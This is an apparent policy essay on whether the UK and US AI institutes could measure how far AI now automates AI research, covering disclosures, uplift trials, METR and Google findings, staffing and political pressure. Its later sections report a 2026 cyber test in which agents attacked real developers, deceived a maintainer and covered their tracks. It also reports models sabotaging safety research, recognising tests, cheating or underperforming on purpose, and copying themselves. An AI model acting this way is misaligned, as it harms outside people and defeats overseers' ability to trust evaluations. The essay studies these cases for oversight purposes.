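Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible chips do what the company claims and checking that there are no hidden ones. Physical measurement might help with the first. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was secretly training a model. It caught all 188 episodes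 in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The detector failed silently when the operator was already training a model during the recording used to teach the detector what was permitted, so an institute would have to supervise that recording. A more basic problem for research automation is that Kimpson's permitted work included inference, which means running a finished model, and research agents writing code are also doing inference. From the current alone, an inspector could probably catch a hidden training run but couldn't tell an agent designing the company's next model from one answering a customer's question.

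Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, where a false statement can bring a penalty, and later move them to a channel with greater liability, such as financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully before signing. That seems right, and the extra checking would be useful even if no auditor ever found a mistake.

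### One company's quarter, reported twice

Larkfield, a fictional developer with 500,000 chips, must report on the first quarter of 2027. The table compares a report that would satisfy today's state laws with one designed to track research automation. All the figures are invented.

| Line | Under today's rules | Designed for research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Our internal frontier models" | L-6, released; L-7, unreleased and doing research since 12 January |
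| Risk assessment | "We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use and found it low" | The same, with the evidence for the finding |
| Research led by AI | Nothing | Agents started jobs using 70% of experiment computing; a named person had approved jobs using 45% |
| Computing given to agents | Nothing | 18% of all computing, up from 12% in the previous quarter |
| Time between generations | Nothing | L-7 started internal work 4 months after L-6; the gap before that was 6.5 months |
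| Total computing | Nothing | 30% more during the 4-month gap than during the 6.5-month gap |
| Researchers' estimates | Nothing | Among 80 researchers chosen at random, the median answer was that their work would have taken 1.7 times as long without AI |
| Incidents | "No critical safety incidents" | The same, plus two cases of agents starting large jobs without the required approval |
| Outside check | None | An auditor compared the job logs with the list of chips; estimated error of up to 6% |

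The shorter report is legal. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so Larkfield might have had nothing to send if it had made no assessments that quarter, though its framework would probably commit it to making some.

An institute could use the longer report to estimate how much of the speedup came from hardware. The gap between generations shrank from 6.5 months to 4, so they are arriving about 1.6 times as fast. Larkfield had 1.3 times the computing power. If progress rises in proportion to computing power and each generation is an equal step forward, hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3 and everything else, including automation, for about 1.25, well short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

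But both assumptions are doubtful, and the researchers' median of 1.7 points to a larger effect, though it measures time spent on tasks, not the pace of progress. An institute couldn't properly certify from this report whether a doubling had happened. It would know which company to examine next, though, and it could compare Larkfield's figures with its rivals' if they all reported in the same form.

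The agents' share of experiments is the most reliable figure, because it comes from logs and an auditor can check it. If a law set the threshold at agents starting half of experiment computing, Larkfield's 70% would exceed it by much more than the 6% error. The researchers' estimates are the least reliable, since staff may overrate the help they get and might slant their answers if they knew the results could slow the company down.

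### The smallest amendment

New York needs the shortest change, because its office may already forward internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The legislature could add one sentence to the clause that requires those summaries:

> Each summary shall state the following, whether or not the developer has assessed any catastrophic risk: (a) the share of research computing used by jobs that AI systems started; (b) the share of all computing used to run AI systems for research; (c) the date each new frontier model entered internal use; and (d) the median estimate by the developer's researchers of how much AI has sped up their work.

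The words "whether or not" matter most, because without them a company could avoid reporting the figures by making no assessment. The figures would be part of a required document, so a company that left them out would face the existing penalties. California would need the same sentence, plus a few words adding internal-use summaries to the reports that its office may send to the federal government.

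New York's financial regulator might be able to require the four figures without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, while California's agency has no such general power. But a company could object that the Act is about catastrophic risk and that the date a model started work isn't a risk, so it would be safer to put the requirement in the statute.

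Federal action could undo either version. Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine names the New York and California laws as prime targets. The administration's policy framework also calls for overriding state laws that regulate "AI development", a term that fits a report on research automation better than an accident report. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that no rules require testing of AI systems engineered by other AI systems. Its author opposes such standards for now because he doubts that policymakers could design them. A duty to report four numbers would be easier to design than a safety standard, though companies would still object to reporting them.

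A federal reporting law would avoid the conflict with Washington. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, according to IFP. But the bill applies to what a model does "when unprompted". Researchers normally tell their agents what to work on, so a company could argue that its busiest agents didn't count. The bill would also require a report only when a model first showed the ability, so it wouldn't provide a regular measure of how much research the model was doing.

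The sentence would fit better in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the government block dangerous models. It would require companies to send confidential summaries of internal-use risk to the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The revised bill would need the same list of figures, and a clause letting CAISI share them with AISI under a confidentiality agreement.

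## Whether a government trial could measure the speed-up

The researchers in Larkfield's invented report guessed that their work would have taken 1.7 times as long without AI. Nobody can check that guess by having one person do the same job with and without AI, because the second attempt would be easier. An uplift trial instead randomly assigns jobs to be done with or without AI. Over enough jobs, the two groups differ on average only in the use of AI, so the difference in time measures its effect. An institute that ran such a trial would have its own figure to compare with the companies'.

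AISI has run this kind of study in biology. Its Frontier AI Trends Report describes one in which people without expertise were almost five times more likely to write a feasible lab plan for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* includes plans for similar studies of hacking and crime, comparing what people can do with an AI model and with an internet search. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a trial on AI researchers, but one could exist, since AISI keeps some of its methods and aims private because its work is sensitive.

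### How the trial would run

Suppose AISI recruits 40 machine learning researchers in spring 2027 and pays them to continue their own projects. They should resemble the people a declaration would be about, but that is difficult because most of those people work for frontier developers. A university researcher with eight chips and a small code base may gain far more or far less from AI than someone who uses a company's private tools to train models on thousands of chips.

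Each researcher lists the jobs they expect to do over the next month, such as finding out why a model's error rate jumps partway through training or testing a cheaper training method at small scale. For each job, they write down what will count as finished and estimate how many hours it would take without AI. AISI could instead set everyone the same tasks. The results would be easier to compare, but the tasks would be less like real research, where choosing what to work on is a large part of the job.

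A computer then assigns each job at random to "AI allowed" or "no AI". If researchers knew the assignment beforehand, they could put their most tedious jobs in the AI group. Every researcher has jobs in both groups, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out.

The researchers log their hours until each job is finished, and a grader who doesn't know which group a job was in checks the work. METR's *Notes* report that recent AI agents wrote solutions that passed the automatic checks in a standard coding test, but that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. If the clock stopped as soon as the code ran, the trial would count time later spent on repairs as time saved by AI.

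AISI would compare the logarithms of the hours each job took, because a single 100-hour job would otherwise outweigh dozens of two-hour ones. If a typical job takes eight hours without AI and five with it, the speed-up is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. AISI would also have to account for abandoned jobs. If researchers tended to give up on the hardest jobs when they couldn't use AI, leaving those jobs out would make AI look less useful than it is.

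### METR's two trials

Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR ran a trial much like this in the first half of 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who submitted 246 tasks from the open-source projects they already worked on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is out of date. The misjudgement still matters, because companies continue to ask their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) put the average overestimate at 40 percentage points. Larkfield's researchers reported that their work would take 1.7 times as long without AI, which equals a 41% time saving. An error of 40 points would account for nearly all of that saving.

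METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. It still sees a use for surveys, though, since they are cheap and easy to run inside a large company.

In August 2025 METR (2026) started a second trial, with ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR called the results an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

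The main cause was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more programmers to refuse.

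A trial can understate the speed-up if programmers hold back the tasks that AI helps with most, even if they do so honestly. Suppose AI makes 60 of a programmer's 100 tasks 1.2 times as fast and the other 40 five times as fast. The geometric mean speed-up is about 2.1, but if the programmer keeps those 40 tasks out of the trial, the measured speed-up is 1.2. An institute with a threshold of two would announce that nobody had crossed it.

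One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so nobody knew exactly how long the first task had taken.

Researchers at a frontier developer would probably refuse more often, since they now direct several days of agent work for each day of their own. The company would also have a reason to refuse. If AI makes a researcher twice as fast, doing half of their tasks without it means finishing a third fewer tasks in the same time.

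METR has suggested shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. It has also considered assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI might refuse to join.

A government could pay participants well and start by recruiting its own machine learning staff. It could also compare the newest model with one from a year earlier, since researchers are more likely to accept an old model than none. This would measure only how much faster people had become that year, so the institute would need earlier trials to work out the total speed-up since before AI.

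### How many jobs it would take

A trial needs more jobs to detect a small speed-up than a large one. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the speed-up and ln r is its natural logarithm. The 1.96 sets the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). The standard deviation of the logarithm of task time, s, measures how much task length varies. If s is 1, a task one standard deviation longer than typical takes about 2.7 times as long.

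For a speed-up of 1.2, ln r is 0.182 and the formula gives about 472 jobs in each group. For a speed-up of 2, ln r is 0.693 and 33 jobs in each group are enough.

| Speed-up to detect | Jobs in each group if s = 1 | Jobs in each group if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,730 | 620 |
| 1.2 | 472 | 170 |
| 1.5 | 95 | 34 |
| 2 | 33 | 12 |

The right-hand column may be realistic. METR's programmers forecast the length of each task before the computer assigned it, so METR could adjust for much of the variation. The confidence interval from its first trial is consistent with an s of about 0.6.

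A government could afford even the larger trials. If a job takes eight hours on average without AI, the trial with 472 jobs in each group needs about 6,900 hours of work, or a little over four weeks from each of the 40 researchers. At $150 an hour, that costs about $1 million. Frontier researchers earn much more than that, but a government could still pay for it.

The formula assumes that the jobs are independent, which would not hold if AISI assigned each researcher to only one group. Suppose each person does ten jobs, and a fifth of the variation in time comes from differences between people. AISI would then need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many jobs, or about 1,320 in each group instead of 472. That would take 264 researchers in total, which is a lot when only thousands of people do frontier research.

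A declaration could need even more jobs, because the institute would have to show that the speed-up exceeded the threshold, not just that it existed. If the threshold were a doubling and the true speed-up were 2.2, AISI would need about 1,730 jobs in each group, as many as for detecting a speed-up of 1.1, because 2.2 is 1.1 times the threshold. A trial could therefore settle a clear case with far fewer jobs than a close one.

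### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten days. Researchers spend six of them writing code, fixing errors and producing charts, and four choosing the question, waiting for training runs and deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the six days of work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.6 days and the project takes 4.6, so the whole project is 10 ÷ 4.6, or about 2.2, times as fast. A trial that included only the coding tasks would measure a speed-up of ten.

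An institute would learn more from finding out how researchers divide their time than from running a larger trial to measure the coding speed-up more precisely. If AI made 60% of a project's work 100 times as fast, the whole project would run only about 2.5 times as fast, whereas speeding up 90% of the work tenfold would make the project run more than five times as fast.

Researchers can also use the time they save to run several projects at once. Waiting for a training run wastes less time if they have other work to do, so a company's total output could rise by more than 2.2 times. At some point the projects would compete for the same chips, and extra help would make less difference.

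Studies of software companies have found the same gap between activity and results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per programmer doubled, and the firm reversed no larger a share of them than before. This is good evidence that the code worked, though an output target also encourages people to split their work into more pieces.

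Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results appear in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. An institute would therefore find a speed-up of up to 2.8 times if it counted coding activity, but 1.3 times if it counted releases. If the threshold were two, the choice of measure could decide whether it was met.

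The same difficulty arises at Anthropic, where contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. One reader pointed out that if programmers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, code output couldn't have more than doubled. An eightfold rise suggests either that each piece of code now needs less other work or that much of the extra code has little value.

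Even a real increase in research labour may not speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments need chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence rules out the strongest form of this worry, since the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power. But shortages could still slow progress later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger models, so more research labour would not bring them sooner without more chips.

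### METR and Google disagree about the pace

The evidence Davidson had in mind comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how fast the models are improving, not task speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing use, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

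The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these results:

- Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
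- Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace and everything else 0.2 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but much less sure of the 80%. Outsiders can't test either judgement properly because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

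Cotra (2026) concluded from this, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Four days after Cotra published this conclusion, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

Google, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It also found that AI has automated some parts of the work but that people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which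 Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

The two companies may be in different positions, but the methods also differ. METR is an outside body, while Google assessed itself, and the companies use different indexes. METR's figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it changed which models to include, so the choice of index could explain a good part of the disagreement.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, appeared to contradict the October report. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in improving AI was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions in five weeks.

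Both statements could be true, because a steady trend doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Suppose an index rises by 14 points in each of two years, but would have risen by only nine in the second year without AI's help, perhaps because the easy improvements had run out. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast in the second year, although a chart would show a straight line. Anthropic's threshold partly covers this case, because one of its comparisons is with the pace expected without AI.

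The choice of historical baseline matters just as much. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on its public index rose by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason at length before answering. An institute that used six points as its baseline would find that the pace of progress had already more than doubled, though a new type of model is a likelier cause than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

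### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

To find out how much of the research AI can do, an institute needs an agreed list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation use O*NET, an American database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 jobs, but its entries are too broad for this purpose. For example, the job closest to that of a frontier AI researcher includes tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

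In June, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. The category for running experiments and systems, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips working and keeping the service for customers reliable. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the work with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large pieces of a task while a person directs it closely. At 4, AI does most of the task from a general request and a person supervises and approves the result.

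Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective. An institute could reduce this problem by having several researchers rate each task separately and publishing how far they disagreed. Deciding which tasks matter is harder. AI systems may never need to write each other memos, so being bad at memo-writing might not hold back automation. They might also make progress by methods that no human researcher uses, which a task list based on human work would miss.

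### What an institute could run itself

AISI or CAISI could do some of this without asking a frontier developer for anything beyond ordinary use of its models.

| Measure | What it would show | What the institute would need from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models on research tasks | What AI can do alone | Nothing |
| A public capability index | The pace of progress in released models | Nothing |
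| A trial with outside researchers | How much faster people do research tasks | Nothing |
| A trial inside a frontier developer | The same, for the people who build frontier models | Permission, staff time and computing power |
| Epoch AI's list, rated by company researchers | Which parts of the research AI does | Honest ratings from staff |
| Pace of progress from internal models | How fast a company is moving before release | Internal test scores, computing records and headcount |

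METR already tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are getting harder to measure, so an institute would have to keep replacing its tests. METR has also looked at other public evidence, such as the rate of discoveries in mathematics and cyber security, and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An institute could follow all of these, but a public index can't reflect a new model until its developer releases it, which may be months after the model starts doing research.

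An institute's own trial may be most useful for measuring speed-ups on different kinds of work, which can then be combined. Suppose AISI tests outside researchers and finds that AI makes coding ten times as fast and analysis twice as fast, but doesn't speed up choosing experiments or waiting for them. Suppose also that a frontier developer reports that its researchers used to spend 45% of their time on coding, 25% on analysis and 30% on the rest. The same work would now take 0.045 + 0.125 + 0.30 = 0.47 of the old time, a speed-up of about 2.1.

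If researchers actually spent 35% of their time on coding, 25% on analysis and 40% on other work, the new total would be 0.56 of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.8. With a threshold of two, AISI's declaration would depend on a difference of ten percentage points in how researchers divided their time, and only the developer would have records of that.

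## Whether the institutes have the staff and the testing record

An institute would need people who know how frontier researchers work, and the money to pay them, to run a trial and combine its results with a developer's own records. AISI has a good deal of both by government standards, and CAISI has much less. Little of either institute's published work is about AI research automation.

### People and money

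The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. They came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. Other reports put the staff at about 250, which may be a more recent count or may include people the newspaper left out. We can't tell from that total how many could judge a research programme.

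The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, or about $480 million, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure appears to cover several years, but even spread over ten, it would give AISI nearly five times as much each year as CAISI will receive this year.

CAISI doesn't appear to publish a headcount. Its entire annual budget would pay about 50 people at $195,000 each, leaving nothing for computing, and a $1 million uplift trial would use a tenth of it. The White House may also be about to take three of CAISI's senior officials.

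AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". This appeal has worked well for recruiting people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. One AISI team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Hiring former lab researchers may work less well for research automation, because knowledge of how a frontier laboratory works goes out of date quickly. An OpenAI researcher who left in January 2026, when each researcher directed about half a day of agent work per day, has never worked the way their former colleagues do now. AISI would have to keep hiring people who had just left.

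Neither institute seems to publish how much computing power it has for tests. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use in a test changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Two institutes could therefore test the same models and disagree about the pace of progress because one had less computing power.

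AISI counted more than 30 models tested by October 2025, while reports credit CAISI with more than 40 evaluations. These totals are hard to compare because one model can go through several evaluations. Neither total shows how many of the tests were related to AI research.

### What they have tested

AISI's founders thought it might track AI systems that build more powerful ones, and a UK government paper from February 2024 still listed this as something to test. But the paper singled out chemical and biological capabilities and offensive hacking as the two areas where unchecked risks could do large-scale harm.

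Those priorities have lasted. AISI's blog carried about 40 posts between February and 26 October 2026, and at least eleven were about hacking, cyber defence or cybercrime, not counting those on the July incident described below. None of the 40 or so posts set out to measure how much of the research at AI companies is now done by AI. The primer on that subject came five weeks later. AISI keeps some research private, so the blog may understate its interest in the question.

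The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 contains the most relevant published results. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. AISI also ran a group of tasks that it calls "simplified AI R&D". In separate tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

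The biology and chemistry tests in the same report are much more thorough. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, had people with doctorates answer them for comparison, and tried some of the models' experimental plans in a laboratory. An equivalent test for AI research would compare the models with experienced frontier researchers on the same tasks, then check whether an improvement found at small scale held up in a large training run. That last step could cost more than CAISI's annual budget.

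Some of AISI's other work is related to automating AI research. In October 2026 it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, to learn whether restricting access to such tools protects anyone. Rebuilding a system from a paper is also a normal part of a research engineer's job. In February it ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks, which is useful practice for an uplift trial.

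In April the AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. These results are relevant to whether a company can trust its research agents, which a government might care about more than speed, but the test didn't measure how much research the agents do.

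CAISI has published less relevant testing. In late 2024, its predecessor and AISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including on software and AI development. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but only for hacking. CAISI doesn't appear to have published anything on how far AI has automated research at American companies.

The New York Times reported in May that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how developers train and create the leading models. The researchers have tested finished models for three years, but they have therefore had little practice judging how a company made one.

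### Four days in July

AISI's skill as a tester came into question after agents attacked real people during one of its hacking tests in July 2026. The test was meant to be a routine comparison of an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. AISI ran seven models 122 times between 25 and 28 July, each time asking an agent to retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents worked inside virtual machines, separate from AISI's other systems. The developers' hacking filters were off, and the agents had internet access for downloading tools.

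The 19 unauthorised actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. The Mythos 5 agent that tried to covertly add malicious code to a public software project first researched the project's maintainers, then used its invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files directly to people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the files.

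Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected software developers for targets because keywords and network records happened to match, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

AISI's security team noticed the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The maintainer had already refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, and helped to remove what the agents had left there. It published its report a week after the discovery. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar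 behaviour, iTnews reports.

AISI acknowledged that the misconfigured prompts, which made the challenge look impossible within the rules, didn't fully explain what happened, because agents with correct instructions misbehaved too. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

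AISI has since changed its procedures. Staff must justify internet access for each test, monitoring can flag or block an agent during a run, and extra checks should catch tasks with no legitimate solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

The follow-up was careful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the agent's working notes from just before it submitted the code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let it continue in a simulation with no internet. Even with 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it correctly answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack,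 but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. AISI agreed terms for sharing the transcripts with Anthropic and is giving them to METR for an independent review.

I think AISI handled the incident honestly and quickly, but it was late to see that models had outgrown its precautions, even in hacking, the field it knows best. A body certifying research automation would have to notice that kind of change on time. The developers made similar mistakes in their own tests, so this is hardly a reason to leave the judgement to them.

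The faulty prompts would also matter in a research test. If a task has no solution, even a capable model will fail it, and the tester may record the failure as a lack of ability.

### When a model recognises the test

GPT-6.2 Astra recognised most of AISI's tests, and other models can often tell tests from real use too. For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, two of them from AISI, collected 746 records of AI conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

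Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test, but the model might not consider the question otherwise. A model that recognises a test may also behave badly because it thinks the situation isn't real. As of late 2025, AISI had found that some models could underperform on purpose when told to, but had found no evidence that any did so unprompted.

AISI is already losing data because models recognise when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July attack because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier Anthropic models partly because it suspected it was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the same doubt about training against scheming. In OpenAI's experiments, that training reduced models' covert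 behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation.

If models can tell when they are being tested, this weakens the evidence that AI research has not been automated more than the evidence that it has. A model that completes a month-long research project in a test can do such a project, whether or not it believed it was being tested, but a model that fails might be unable to do it or might not have tried.

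A made-up example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose an institute initially thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do the work of a research engineer. A capable model passes the test 90% of the time, and an incapable one passes by luck 5% of the time. If models always try to pass, a failure leaves about a 10% chance that the model is capable, and a pass leaves about a 5% chance that it isn't. If capable models instead recognise the test and deliberately fail it 40% of the time, a failure leaves a 33% chance that the model is capable, while a pass leaves only an 8% chance that it isn't.

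An institute could still defend a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, but a finding that none has would be wrong far too often to reassure anyone. Limits on computing also make it easier to miss a crossing, because an agent given too little computing looks weaker than it is.

A model that recognises a test may cheat, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the record of a passed test before trusting the result. Findings from a company's logs of real work avoid most of this problem because they don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. This gives an institute another reason to want those logs, particularly if it plans to announce that a threshold is still some way off.

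### Former and future employers

AISI has some of the same conflicts of interest that company researchers would bring to an advisory committee, since some of its staff came from developers and could earn far more by going back. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few people would give up a gain that large, and a junior researcher with unsold shares might be tempted not to disclose them.

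Such interests could push a verdict either way, since a declaration could both restrict a company and advertise it. Someone hoping for a job at the company would probably avoid embarrassing it. But people who take a large pay cut to work on AI risk tend to be worried about it already, and may be quick to believe a threshold has been crossed.

Parliament has started to take an interest in a related case. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister that Clifford's plan to keep that post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic "creates a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

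Stepping aside from assessments of a former employer would be awkward in a small team. An eight-person AISI team working on research automation might include two people from OpenAI. If both withdrew whenever the team assessed OpenAI, the other six would lose the only colleagues who knew how the company keeps its records. AISI could let the two explain the records without taking part in the verdict, and publish everyone's past employers and shareholdings with the verdict. Barring staff from joining a developer for a year after judging it would be stronger protection, but it would put off some of the recruits AISI most needs.

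## Political pressure to declare or to stay silent

An analyst who once worked at OpenAI can sit out an assessment of OpenAI, but AISI and CAISI can't separate themselves from their own governments, which fund them, choose their heads and have plans for AI that a declaration could help or hurt. The US government's plans give CAISI several reasons to keep quiet about American companies, while the UK government's plans give AISI reasons both to declare and to stay silent.

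### CAISI's job description

When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that regulations had been "used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The statement gave CAISI six tasks, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists almost word for word. The last is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards.

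If CAISI found that an American company had automated its AI research, publishing the finding would give regulators in Brussels and London a better argument for the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. CAISI must also focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Research automation isn't on that list, though "such as" implies that the list isn't exhaustive. An official who would rather not publish could therefore cite the mandate as a respectable reason, without anyone ordering them to stay silent. SAGE's modellers were slow to study lockdowns in much the same way.

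The 2025 AI Action Plan, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, added to this pressure. A White House fact sheet on Executive Order 14409, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". The plan also told CAISI to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

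International competition also gives an institute reasons to declare that research has been automated, depending on whose laboratory is involved. CAISI has to assess that competition, and a finding that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research would be a strong argument for more American chips and looser American regulation. Even a finding about an American company might suit the White House if officials could present it as proof of the country's lead.

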